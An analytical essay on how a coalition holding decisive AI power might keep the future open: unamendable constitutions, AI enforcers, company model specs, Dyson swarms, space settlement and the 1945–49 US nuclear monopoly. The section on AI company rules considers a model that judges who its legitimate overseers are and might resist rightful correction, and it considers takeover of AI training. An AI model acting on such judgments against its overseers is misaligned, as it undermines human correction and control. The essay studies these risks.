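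Judges have had to decide much of what the clause forbids. In 1968 parliament amended the constitution so that the state could intercept some communications without ever telling the people concerned, and could replace review by the courts with review by a body that parliament appointed. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three, and the dissenters thought that it breached the eternity clause. So an unamendable guarantee of human dignity and the rule of law did not settle how much secret surveillance the state could carry out.

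Germany also has ways of changing course that an AI-enforced constitution might lack. Its constitutional judges serve a single twelve-year term, so new people regularly reinterpret the eternity clause. Article 146 provides for the Basic Law to lapse if the German people freely adopt another constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the clause would limit the new one. If the arrangement became intolerable, soldiers and officials could stop defending it.

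Other countries' experience suggests that unamendable clauses have not kept constitutions fixed for long. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in fewer than a fifth of the constitutions adopted before 1945, but in more than half of those adopted from 1989 to 2013. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years and found that constitutions generally last longer when they are easier to amend. One likely explanation is that people who can't amend a constitution replace it instead. If an AI system prevented them from replacing it, they would have to live with the constitution's errors.

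Honduras shows how a ruler can get around an unamendable clause. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade anyone to amend the limit. In 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The chamber set the limit aside in 2015, and Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress in 2012, won a second term in a disputed election. An original AI interpreter, with copies stored in many places, would be much harder to replace than four judges. This is an advantage of an AI-enforced constitution, but it would protect bad clauses as well as good ones. The US Constitution at first barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Congress was able to ban the trade from January 1, 1808 only because that protection had an expiry date.

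### A nanny with a deadline, or a procedure without conclusions

Two older proposals try to limit how much an enforcement system fixes. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies while people worked out how to proceed. Goertzel would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

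The deadline limits how long any mistake can last, which Article 79(3) doesn't do. But Goertzel's Nanny would hand the world to a more intelligent AI, not directly to people. Somebody would have to choose that AI's goals, and the struggle over that choice could begin long before the handover. The Nanny would also have substantive tasks, such as helping to end disease, scarcity and involuntary death. These aims are attractive, but ending involuntary death would affect how many people there can be and whether new generations ever replace old ones, both of which the coalition wanted to leave open.

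Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) would give an AI a procedure instead of conclusions. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky's concern was partly security, since people would have less reason to fight over the AI's starting instructions if those instructions favoured nobody. The coalition could tell its rivals that their wishes would count as much as its own, and a rival who believed this would have less reason to keep a hidden warhead.

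The procedure would still fix a good deal, because its designers would have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, how to idealise them, and how much agreement to require before acting. If they started with the wishes of living humans, then animals and digital minds would have a say only to the extent that the idealised humans wanted them to. Yudkowsky hoped that the procedure's results could replace the procedure itself, so that an early mistake need not be permanent. But a faulty extrapolation might produce results that preserve its faults. The AI might also take an afternoon to predict what people would conclude after a century of reflection, and act on that prediction without anyone having done the reflecting.

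### The rules that AI companies write now

OpenAI has instructed its models not to act on predictions of what people will eventually decide. It revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model can point out a consequence that someone has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of their decision as a decision they have already made. The models must also support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any evidence that somebody has compromised the oversight.

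Mowshowitz reports that the revision left OpenAI's "red-line principles" unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that its models should never help anyone create weapons of mass destruction or carry out mass surveillance, and that humanity should control how AI is used. A model that followed these principles would refuse to help build Bostrom's Panopticon, even if that were the only way to stop the weapons. The coalition would have to change the principles before it could build its enforcement system.

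OpenAI also wants to avoid AI whose benefits or control belong to a few people, as it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A victory by the coalition would have ended that competition.

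Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train its Claude models and treats it as the final authority on how they should behave. The January 2026 version addresses the problem by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. An AI guard that could refuse would restore some of the protection that human soldiers used to provide.

Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and expects to revise the document as its understanding improves. These provisions make errors correctable, but they raise the amendment dilemma again. Someone who gained control of training could remove the refusal, and a model that accepted all correction would let them. The word "legitimate" is supposed to prevent this, but the model would then have to judge, during a coup, who its rightful overseers were. If it judged wrongly, it might resist a rightful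 correction or assist the plotters.

The training might also fail. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. It also says that Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A system for policing the planet would be highly specialised, so it might not fit either.

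For now, the companies make the amendments. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to follow them, while developers and users work within those limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the October revision, the company moved its rule on controlling side effects from a level users can't override to one they can, as Mowshowitz notes with regret. This arrangement lets a company correct mistakes quickly, and if it makes a bad change, customers can leave, rivals can offer something better and governments can step in. If the coalition amended its enforcement system in the same way, outsiders could object but couldn't make it reverse the change.

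## Does a dominant actor have to claim space early to keep others out?

The coalition can enforce its rules only where it has sensors and force, which at the start of the century means on and near Earth. If a dissident group settled elsewhere and grew strong, the coalition might never be able to apply its rules to them. It could claim the best places first, but it promised to put off certain decisions for a hundred years, including how to divide up the stars. Whether it has to break that promise depends on how fast someone else could build an unbeatable position around the Sun or another star.

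### Collectors that build more collectors

The Sun gives out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Someone could capture it by putting an enormous number of solar collectors into orbit around the Sun, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how long this would take if machines did all the work, including building more machines.

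The scenario starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn half of it into collectors that beam power back to the mine. A tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Because new collectors power further mining, the work keeps accelerating. The machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and remove most of its material in the last four.

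These assumptions imply that each square metre of collector pays for about 135 square metres of new collector every year, which start work five years later. If A(t) is the total area after t years, then

A′(t) = 135 × A(t − 5).

Once growth settles down, the area multiplies by about 2.7 every year, or about 50 times in four years. To catch up immediately, a rival who started four years late would have to launch about 50 times as much equipment as the leader began with. Under other assumptions about the early years, the multiple is closer to 80. If the leader had spent $1 billion, the rival would need $50 billion to $80 billion, and might not have enough rockets to launch what it bought.

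In this model, both builders multiply at the same rate, so the leader's relative advantage stays constant for most of the build-up. The lead becomes decisive once the swarm captures nearly all the sunlight, because the follower can no longer catch up by growing. If the two builders draw on the same material and leave each other alone, a one-year lead gives the leader 73% of the finished swarm, a two-year lead 88%, and a four-year lead 98%.

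A complete swarm that turned a third of the sun's light into usable power would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, or 6 trillion times what humanity uses now. A thousandth of a swarm would supply 6 billion times present human use, or about 700,000 times all the sunlight that falls on Earth. (The figure of 700 million sometimes given for a thousandth of a swarm is actually for a complete one.) The swarm reaches a thousandth of its final size about seven years before it is complete. It matches humanity's present power use in about the eleventh year, when it covers some 6,600 square kilometres. The coalition would therefore want to notice a rival's swarm within its first decade, when the rival could still pass it off as an asteroid mine.

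### Whether the contest would end on Earth

Machines that can copy themselves on Mercury can also copy themselves on Earth, where the economy could grow enormously before it ran out of room. Everyone who had such machines would start using them immediately, since even a year's delay would be a serious disadvantage. The strongest party on Earth could then stop the others from launching anything. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists taking control of space resources and disarming other militaries among the things the first project to build superintelligence might quickly do. On this view, a coalition that dominates Earth has already secured control of space.

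Tom Davidson describes a peaceful route to such a position in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on more workers, so a bigger economy also grows faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only threefold, and the first produces 98% of the total.

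A bloc could outgrow everyone else only if it started with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would also have to accept some loss of trade and stop others from copying its technology. Davidson is least sure that it could prevent copying, since a rival that buys a robot can take it apart. A coalition of states with the best AI could plausibly do all this, though a single democracy probably wouldn't try.

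Space matters in Davidson's argument mainly because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the coalition produces 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology reaches its limits, the rest of the world should catch up. But if everyone has meanwhile claimed sunlight in proportion to their output, the coalition keeps 90% of the energy permanently. Davidson leaves open whether a leader could take more than its proportional share. Forethought's podcast lists some reasons it might, including scarce orbital slots and the use of material already in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

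The same reasoning applies inside the coalition. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this should be wary of letting any member, even one they trust today, start a private swarm. A joint ban on large-scale industry beyond Earth would protect them from each other as well as from outsiders, and would let them postpone deciding who owns the sunlight.

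A ban is weaker if the coalition isn't watching space closely. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that defensive AI systems will probably work for police forces, militaries or governments whose mandates may not extend to colonising space. A hostile AI would have no such restriction. The coalition would need sensors, and probably some weapons, well beyond Earth orbit. These would be small compared with a swarm, but rivals couldn't easily tell whether an outpost was there to enforce the ban or to begin a claim.

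### Blocking departures with debris

Fin Moorhouse's estimates in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) suggest that filling Earth's orbits with debris would be a poor way for the coalition to stop departures without inspecting every rocket. A departing rocket now has only about a one in two million chance of a fatal collision, mainly because it crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes. Even after a runaway chain of satellite collisions, on very pessimistic assumptions, about 78% of departing rockets would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

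Debris released deliberately could do more to stop launches. If someone released M kilograms of dense pellets a millimetre across, a departing rocket would hit about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × M of them on average. With 60,000 tonnes of pellets, each rocket would take about ten hits, and only about one in 22,000 would escape them all. (Moorhouse's text gives a tenth of this mass, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes.) For comparison, rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes into orbit in 2024.

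This formula assumes that every hit destroys the rocket. The International Space Station has thin outer shields that break small debris into a spray, which a second layer absorbs, and rockets could carry something similar. Moorhouse expects that blocking launches would take perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much debris as the formula gives. The coalition would also have to keep replacing small fragments as they fall back to Earth, and the debris would wreck the satellites the coalition uses to look for hidden weapons. Inspecting launch sites would be easier, since they are very hard to conceal. Inspectors could also let harmless rockets through.

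Moorhouse worries somewhat more about an actor that sets up a self-sufficient base off Earth and then keeps everyone else from leaving. The people left behind would have a strong motive to attack as soon as they understood the plan, and Moorhouse thinks an actor strong enough to resist them could probably take over Earth directly. But other actors would suspect this plan if the coalition built a large Moon base while restricting their launches.

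### How easily someone could leave for the stars

Reaching other galaxies would take little of a Dyson swarm's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine probes that each carry a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself, then whatever else it needs. Launching enough probes to reach every galaxy within range would take between 24 minutes and six hours of the Sun's output, depending on the probes' speed and the type of braking rocket. The slowest probes, which weigh 35 tonnes and travel at half the speed of light, could reach 116 million galaxies, while the fastest, at 99% of light speed, could reach about 4 billion.

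Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. The two researchers chose that size because an acorn of about one gram can build an oak tree. A 1980 design based on much more conservative technology weighed 500 tonnes, and the same launches would take 754 to 11,400 years with replicators of that size.

The weight of the replicator also determines who could leave. With the light version, launching one probe at half the speed of light takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half. Someone with a billionth of a complete swarm could launch one about every two hours. With the heavy version, the same person would have to save energy for about 4,000 years to launch one. If light replicators prove possible, building a swarm and letting many people use parts of it would make escape much easier, so the coalition's safest course might be to leave most of the Sun's energy uncollected.

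Someone may get away even so, but the coalition could overtake a slow probe if it had faster ones. If an escaping probe travels at v₁ to a star D light-years away, and the coalition's pursuer travels at v₂, both as fractions of light speed, the pursuer arrives first as long as it leaves within

D × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

years. Against a probe at half the speed of light, a pursuer at 99% of light speed could start about four years late and still be first to the nearest star. It could start about fifty years late for a star fifty light-years away. This advantage nearly vanishes if the rival can also reach 99%. The pursuer would also need to arrive early enough to prepare for the other probe.

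Without rivals, a dominant actor would lose very little by waiting to claim space. The expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that humanity loses about one part in five billion of what it could eventually reach with each year of delay. Over a hundred years, the loss would be about one part in 50 million. A coalition that gave up its reflection to save that much would be making a very bad trade, so the case for hurrying depends almost entirely on whether others might claim space first.

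### Why a settled star might be hard to take

The answer depends largely on whether a settled place takes fewer resources to hold than to conquer, a condition known as defence dominance. Millidge (2025) considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. In this scenario, each galaxy is run by its own civilisation with fully mature technology, and neither civilisation can travel faster than light.

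The attacker's most dangerous weapon is a laser powered by all the stars in a galaxy. At 10³⁵ watts, it could deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about two milliseconds (Millidge's figure of ten microseconds is too short), and the target would have no warning before the beam hit. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a planet or star, which moves predictably, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random every few thousand years.

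Projectiles travelling at 90% of light speed can steer towards a moving target, but they give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender only has to push them aside. A sideways nudge of one metre per second, a year before impact, moves a projectile more than 30,000 kilometres off course, which is over twice the width of Earth. The projectile can correct its path, but it has limited fuel, whereas the defender's lasers can draw power from a star. Invasion ships have the worst prospects, because they must slow down for thousands of years with their exhaust pointing at the defender, which makes them hard to hide.

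An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that the lasers would need far wider apertures than Millidge assumes. That seems right, because focusing infrared light on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in Andromeda would take an aperture roughly as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, rather than the few thousand kilometres in Millidge's essay. But needing a wider aperture makes attack harder, so the objection supports Millidge's conclusion.

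The coalition would worry more about neighbouring stars, where Millidge thinks defenders have a much smaller advantage. A beam aimed at a target ten light-years away relies on information that is only twenty years old when the beam arrives. Opinions about wars between neighbouring stars are also less settled. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), the forum writer JordanStone predicted that wars between star systems would favour the attacker. In the follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), JordanStone thinks that physics probably favours the defender but that the size of the advantage is hard to determine.

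Defence dominance would make the coalition safer, because a group that left in anger and built a civilisation around another star still couldn't conquer the Solar System. But it would also protect the group's territory from the coalition. In Wiblin's summary of Millidge's argument for 80,000 Hours, "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it". Millidge concludes that a young civilisation should settle early to get its share.

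So the coalition would have less reason to fear attack and more reason to fear being shut out of territory. Its promise covers the whole future, and settlers who filled a thousand star systems with their descendants would permanently decide some of the open questions for those systems. If they also tortured digital minds there, nobody could stop them. Their departure would be much harder to ignore for a coalition that feels responsible for keeping every question open than for one that cared only about surviving.

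The coalition could still remove a young settlement before it had built its defences, but only if the settlement was close enough. Suppose a settlement needs 36 years to become secure, about the time it takes to complete a swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. If the coalition learned of the settlement only when light from it reached Earth, and then sent a force at 99% of light speed, the two trips would together take about two years per light-year of distance. The force would arrive in time only if the settlement was within about 18 light-years. To stop a more distant settlement, the coalition would have to detect the launch.

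Aliens give a dominant actor much less reason to hurry. Millidge warns that any advanced civilisation nearby could destroy Earth without notice, and thinks humanity should soon move some people into habitats on unpredictable paths. But life on Earth has been visible for at least hundreds of millions of years and nobody has attacked it, so Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely. If Earth has been exposed for a billion years, a naive estimate of the chance of an attack in the next century is about one in ten million. The true risk could be higher, because only people on a planet that has escaped attack can make this estimate. A few scattered habitats near the Sun would reduce the risk without anyone claiming another star.

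### More settlements, more chances of disaster

JordanStone's main argument gives the coalition a reason to restrict settlement that is unrelated to its own power. Some catastrophes might spread across a whole galaxy wherever they began. In vacuum decay, for example, a sufficiently extreme experiment would tip empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Defence dominance would not help, because it protects resources from people who want to take them, and vacuum decay would destroy the resources themselves.

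If each of N independent settlements has a probability p of starting such a catastrophe in a century, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each settlement had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, a million settlements would have a 63% chance of doing so. JordanStone quotes Ord as saying that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

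Settlement also protects against disasters that destroy only one planet, so the total risk can fall at first and then rise as planets are added. A simple model in the comments on JordanStone's first post gives each planet a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. With one planet, civilisation has about a 10% chance of ending in a century. With two, the chance is about 1%, and with six it reaches its minimum of about 7 in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a few settlements could provide most of the safety that supporters of space colonisation hope for.

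The argument depends on unresolved physics. JordanStone's own estimate of the chance that any galaxy-wide catastrophe is possible ranges "from 20% to 70% depending on the day". Finnveden replied to the first post that an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy hostile self-replicating machines, and that people would find solutions if settlement predictably led to disaster. Another commenter, Buck, suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. The formula also treats settlements as independent. If they all ran the same well-tested AI, they might all be safe or all make the same fatal mistake.

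Philosophers had a similar argument earlier. Torres (2018), in *Space colonization and suffering risks*, argued that descendants scattered across space would diverge in biology and belief until they could neither understand nor trust one another. Each would have reason to strike first, and no central government could keep the peace over such distances, so Torres recommended delaying colonisation. Ćirković (2019) replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture of endless conflict was largely unpersuasive, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. If defence takes few resources, Torres's wars become less likely, though descendants would still diverge. Ćirković's objection is strongest against a permanent ban and much weaker against a delay of a century, after which people could still settle almost everything.

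Distance makes central government very difficult. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply takes more than eight years. In a hundred years, Earth could complete one exchange with a settlement fifty light-years away and none with anyone further off. JordanStone thinks a government able to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes would have to expand at least as fast as the settlers, detect every dangerous activity and be impossible to overthrow, and concedes that this "has very authoritarian vibes". Such a government would fix who holds power more firmly than anything else the coalition has considered. Keeping people in one planetary system for a hundred years would require far less monitoring and enforcement.

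### Four policies and what each would fix

The coalition has roughly four ways to deal with the stars during its century:

| Policy | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and use | Owners, and much of what the resources are for | Systems not yet reached | Gives many people the energy to leave |
| Claim and hold unused | The holder | The eventual use | Others must trust the holder to give it up |
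| Forbid all departures | A gatekeeper, while the ban lasts | Owners and uses | One undetected launch could defeat it |
| Send probes that await instructions | Whom the probes obey, and their standing orders | The eventual use | Nobody can reliably recall them |

Claiming and using the stars would break the promise most plainly. The coalition could call the arrangements provisional, but they wouldn't be provisional in practice once people had homes and votes in a star system. JordanStone suggests having machines harvest distant stars where no independent society lives. That would avoid creating new voters, but it would consume material that people might have decided to leave alone after the reflection.

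Holding star systems in trust looks more neutral than using them. The dominant actor could keep small defended stations in many systems and promise to hand them over at the end of the century, but it would have trouble making that promise credible. Rivals who saw the stations being launched would also have to decide quickly whether to send their own.

A ban on departures is the easiest of the four to reverse. If those taking part in the reflection decide in year 60 that people should go, the coalition can lift the ban that week and will have lost about one part in 80 million of the reachable universe. But the coalition might never lift it. The force that inspects every launch would have reasons to preserve itself, and people who have lived under a ban for a century may no longer want to leave. The ban would need an expiry date, but ships that left on the day it expired couldn't be called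 back either.

The coalition could combine the ban with a reserve of fast probes, designed in advance and kept ready near the Sun. It would launch them only after detecting an escape, to reach the escaper's likely targets first. This would work if the coalition could detect launches and had faster probes than its rivals, as it might during the early years of its lead, but it would fail against an equally fast rival. The coalition would be under the most pressure to send the probes early if it expected to lose its technological lead before the century ended.

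### What a probe has to know when it leaves

MacAskill says that a small spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival, including a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The coalition could launch such probes in its first year and wait until the end of the century to tell them what to do. But a probe would need some goals to reach its destination and build the array, and the coalition would have to choose those goals before the reflection had reached any conclusions.

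Before a probe reaches its target system, somebody has to decide what it may take apart. If one of the planets there has microbes, they must decide whether the probe may mine it and, if so, whether it must preserve samples. The probe also needs orders for what to do when another probe arrives. If it yields, it hasn't kept anybody out, but if it fights, the coalition has started a war that nobody on Earth will hear about for years. The coalition can't wait until then to give these orders, because the reason for sending the probe early is to stop other claimants.

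The probe must also be able to recognise who is entitled to instruct it. If it obeys whoever has a secret key, a faction that steals the key in year 99 gains control of the star systems the probes hold. If it judges for itself whether the sender is legitimate, it needs a definition of legitimacy, which raises the same difficulties that a rule-bound AI enforcer would face on Earth. It also needs a rule for what to do if no instructions arrive. A probe that waits forever would keep its star system closed even if humanity had died out, while one that eventually follows a default plan would let that plan determine how the system is governed from then on.

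The distance to a star determines how long a probe has to rely on these orders. If the coalition launches in year 0 and sends its decision in year 100, a probe to a star D light-years away at a fraction v of light speed waits

100 + D − D/v

years after it arrives. At half the speed of light, it would wait about 96 years at the nearest star and 50 years at a star fifty light-years away. Beyond a hundred light-years the message would overtake it on the way. At 99% of light speed, it would have to wait at any star closer than about 9,900 light-years. Slower probes would therefore leave much less to the founders' early opinions, but a faster rival could beat them to the stars.

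The probe is unlikely to run short of memory. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a gram of diamond could in principle store about twenty times as much data as humanity has. The coalition could load thousands of complete plans and later send a short message to select one, though none would reflect anything people learned after launch. It could also send new plans by radio, as long as it had originally programmed the probe to accept them.

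### Law and practice

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use and occupation. The coalition's states would breach it by annexing Mars, but it is less clear that they would by surrounding the Sun with satellites, since Article I leaves every state free to use space and launching a satellite doesn't claim territory. American law has also let companies own the material they mine in space since 2015. Someone could therefore take most of the Sun's light one licensed satellite at a time without announcing a claim. Any state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

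The Artemis Accords, American-led principles from 2020 that more than fifty countries have signed, state that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones around operations on the Moon and elsewhere, within which others should coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The zones are meant to be temporary and to respect free access. But a zone lasts as long as the operation inside it, so one around a base or a power station may have no planned end.

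NASA has already reasoned as the coalition might. In a directive that became public in August 2025, its acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered work on a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor to be ready for launch to the Moon by 2030. China and Russia had announced plans for a lunar reactor by the mid-2030s, and Duffy warned that the first country to place one could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hinder the United States. The treaty gives nobody the right to declare such a zone, but NASA sped up its own plans for fear that someone might do so anyway. A Chinese official who read the directive could reasonably have feared the same of the United States.

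Companies are also applying for large amounts of orbital space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, about ninety times the number of active satellites in Moorhouse's count from a month earlier. The filing described the project as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. A million satellites would still be a negligible part of a Dyson swarm, but regulators are setting the rules for such a swarm as they consider requests like this.

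Several people have proposed limits. JordanStone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people have solved the problems of galaxy-wide catastrophe and government. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill favours delaying space settlement and the extraction of space resources to keep options open, partly because a country or company could use the Solar System's resources to make a temporary advantage permanent. Martin Elvis and Tony Milligan proposed in 2019 that humanity use no more than an eighth of the Solar System's resources and leave the rest as wilderness. An economy growing at 3.5% a year would use up everything about 60 years after reaching an eighth, so the limit leaves some time to slow down.

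That margin would be far too small for machines whose numbers grow 2.7-fold each year. They would go from capturing an eighth of the Sun's light to capturing all of it in about two years. To give people twenty years' warning, a limit would have to apply when a swarm had reached about three billionths of its full size, much earlier than a moratorium written for ordinary mining companies would take effect.

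The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 offers a more useful rule. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the treaty neither recognised nor cancelled their claims. It provided that nothing anyone did while the treaty was in force could strengthen a claim or create a new one, so countries gained no legal advantage from rushing to build bases. The coalition could adopt the same rule for space, which would let scientists work on Mars without gaining a claim to it. But settlers in a well-defended star system wouldn't need anyone to recognise their claim, so the rule would protect the reflection only while inspectors could still stop ships from leaving.

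## What have states with a decisive military lead done with it?

Countries could agree to freeze their claims to Antarctica because they lost little by waiting. Waiting is harder for a state whose military lead won't last. The modern state that has come closest to the coalition's position is probably the United States between August 1945, when it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In those four years the American government offered to give the weapon up on terms that Moscow refused, decided against a preventive war, and went on making bombs.

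### A small arsenal

The US Department of Energy (1993) has declassified the size of the stockpile for each year. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures:

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The official count is probably the better one. By either count, the United States had the fewest bombs when its monopoly was safest, and it had more in 1950, after the monopoly ended, than in any year of the monopoly.

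In September 1944 two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years, which turned out to be nearly right. But most of the government expected a much longer lead, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. One early war plan assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956.

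### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous nuclear work. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would eventually hand over its bombs, but the committee set no date for the country to stop making them.

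The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that this asked the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months and punish violations under their own laws. When the UN's atomic commission voted in December, ten members supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

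Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. American support was also weak, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The coalition would face a similar difficulty, because it would ask its neighbours to reveal their hidden weapons while it kept its own.

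An agreement in 1946 would also have been dangerous, because it would have built two mistakes into a permanent world authority. The planners believed that chemists could "denature" uranium so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is impossible. They also believed that uranium ore was rare enough to control at the mine, but by the 1950s it had proved much more common. The coalition would know more than Baruch's advisers did, but it too would be designing institutions around a new technology.

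### The case for striking first

Some of those who wanted to exploit the atomic monopoly were trying to prevent a worse war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, thought that only a world government could prevent atomic war and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. He wanted the Western powers to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. He admitted that he didn't expect the Russians to yield without a war (*BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*). He thought that if the Red Army overran western Europe, the region would be lost to civilisation for centuries, but that war would be worthwhile "even at such a price".

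But Russell had become more willing to wait. Professional strategists had told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than sixteen months after he wrote the letter.

Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat of war, which Moscow could have averted by accepting inspection. That fairly describes his public statements, but someone who makes a threat, expects it to fail and accepts the resulting war comes close to advocating the war. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war, he replied that it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996).

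The mathematician John von Neumann supported bombing the Soviet Union and attached no conditions. He reportedly said that if others proposed bombing it tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Blitz traces the remark to a *Life* magazine article published shortly after von Neumann's death in 1957, so the wording may not be exact.

Several senior officers reached the same view from the theory of air power. They reasoned that since nobody could reliably stop bombers in flight, the only defence was to destroy them on the ground. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows how this reasoning changed the meaning of aggression. In a 1947 report written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, merely building a force intended for America's destruction was an overt act of war, so destroying that force counted as self-defence. By the same reasoning, the coalition could treat any rival's data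 centre as an attack.

In December 1947 the board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The board also wanted a law making it the president's duty to order atomic strikes to head off an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for President Truman's attention and told him the decision was political.

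### Why the government refused

Preventive war never became American policy. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", though Gentile cautions that Truman was projecting later ideas about deterrence onto a time when planners thought mainly about winning. In 1950 the Air Force's chief of staff removed Anderson as head of the Air War College after Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview. The fullest official reasoning is in *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper that Truman received in April 1950, after the monopoly had ended. *NSC 68* rejected a surprise attack for three main reasons: bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender, Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, and the attack would be "morally corrosive" at home and make a decent peace harder to build. It allowed the United States to strike first only if a Soviet attack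 was already on its way.

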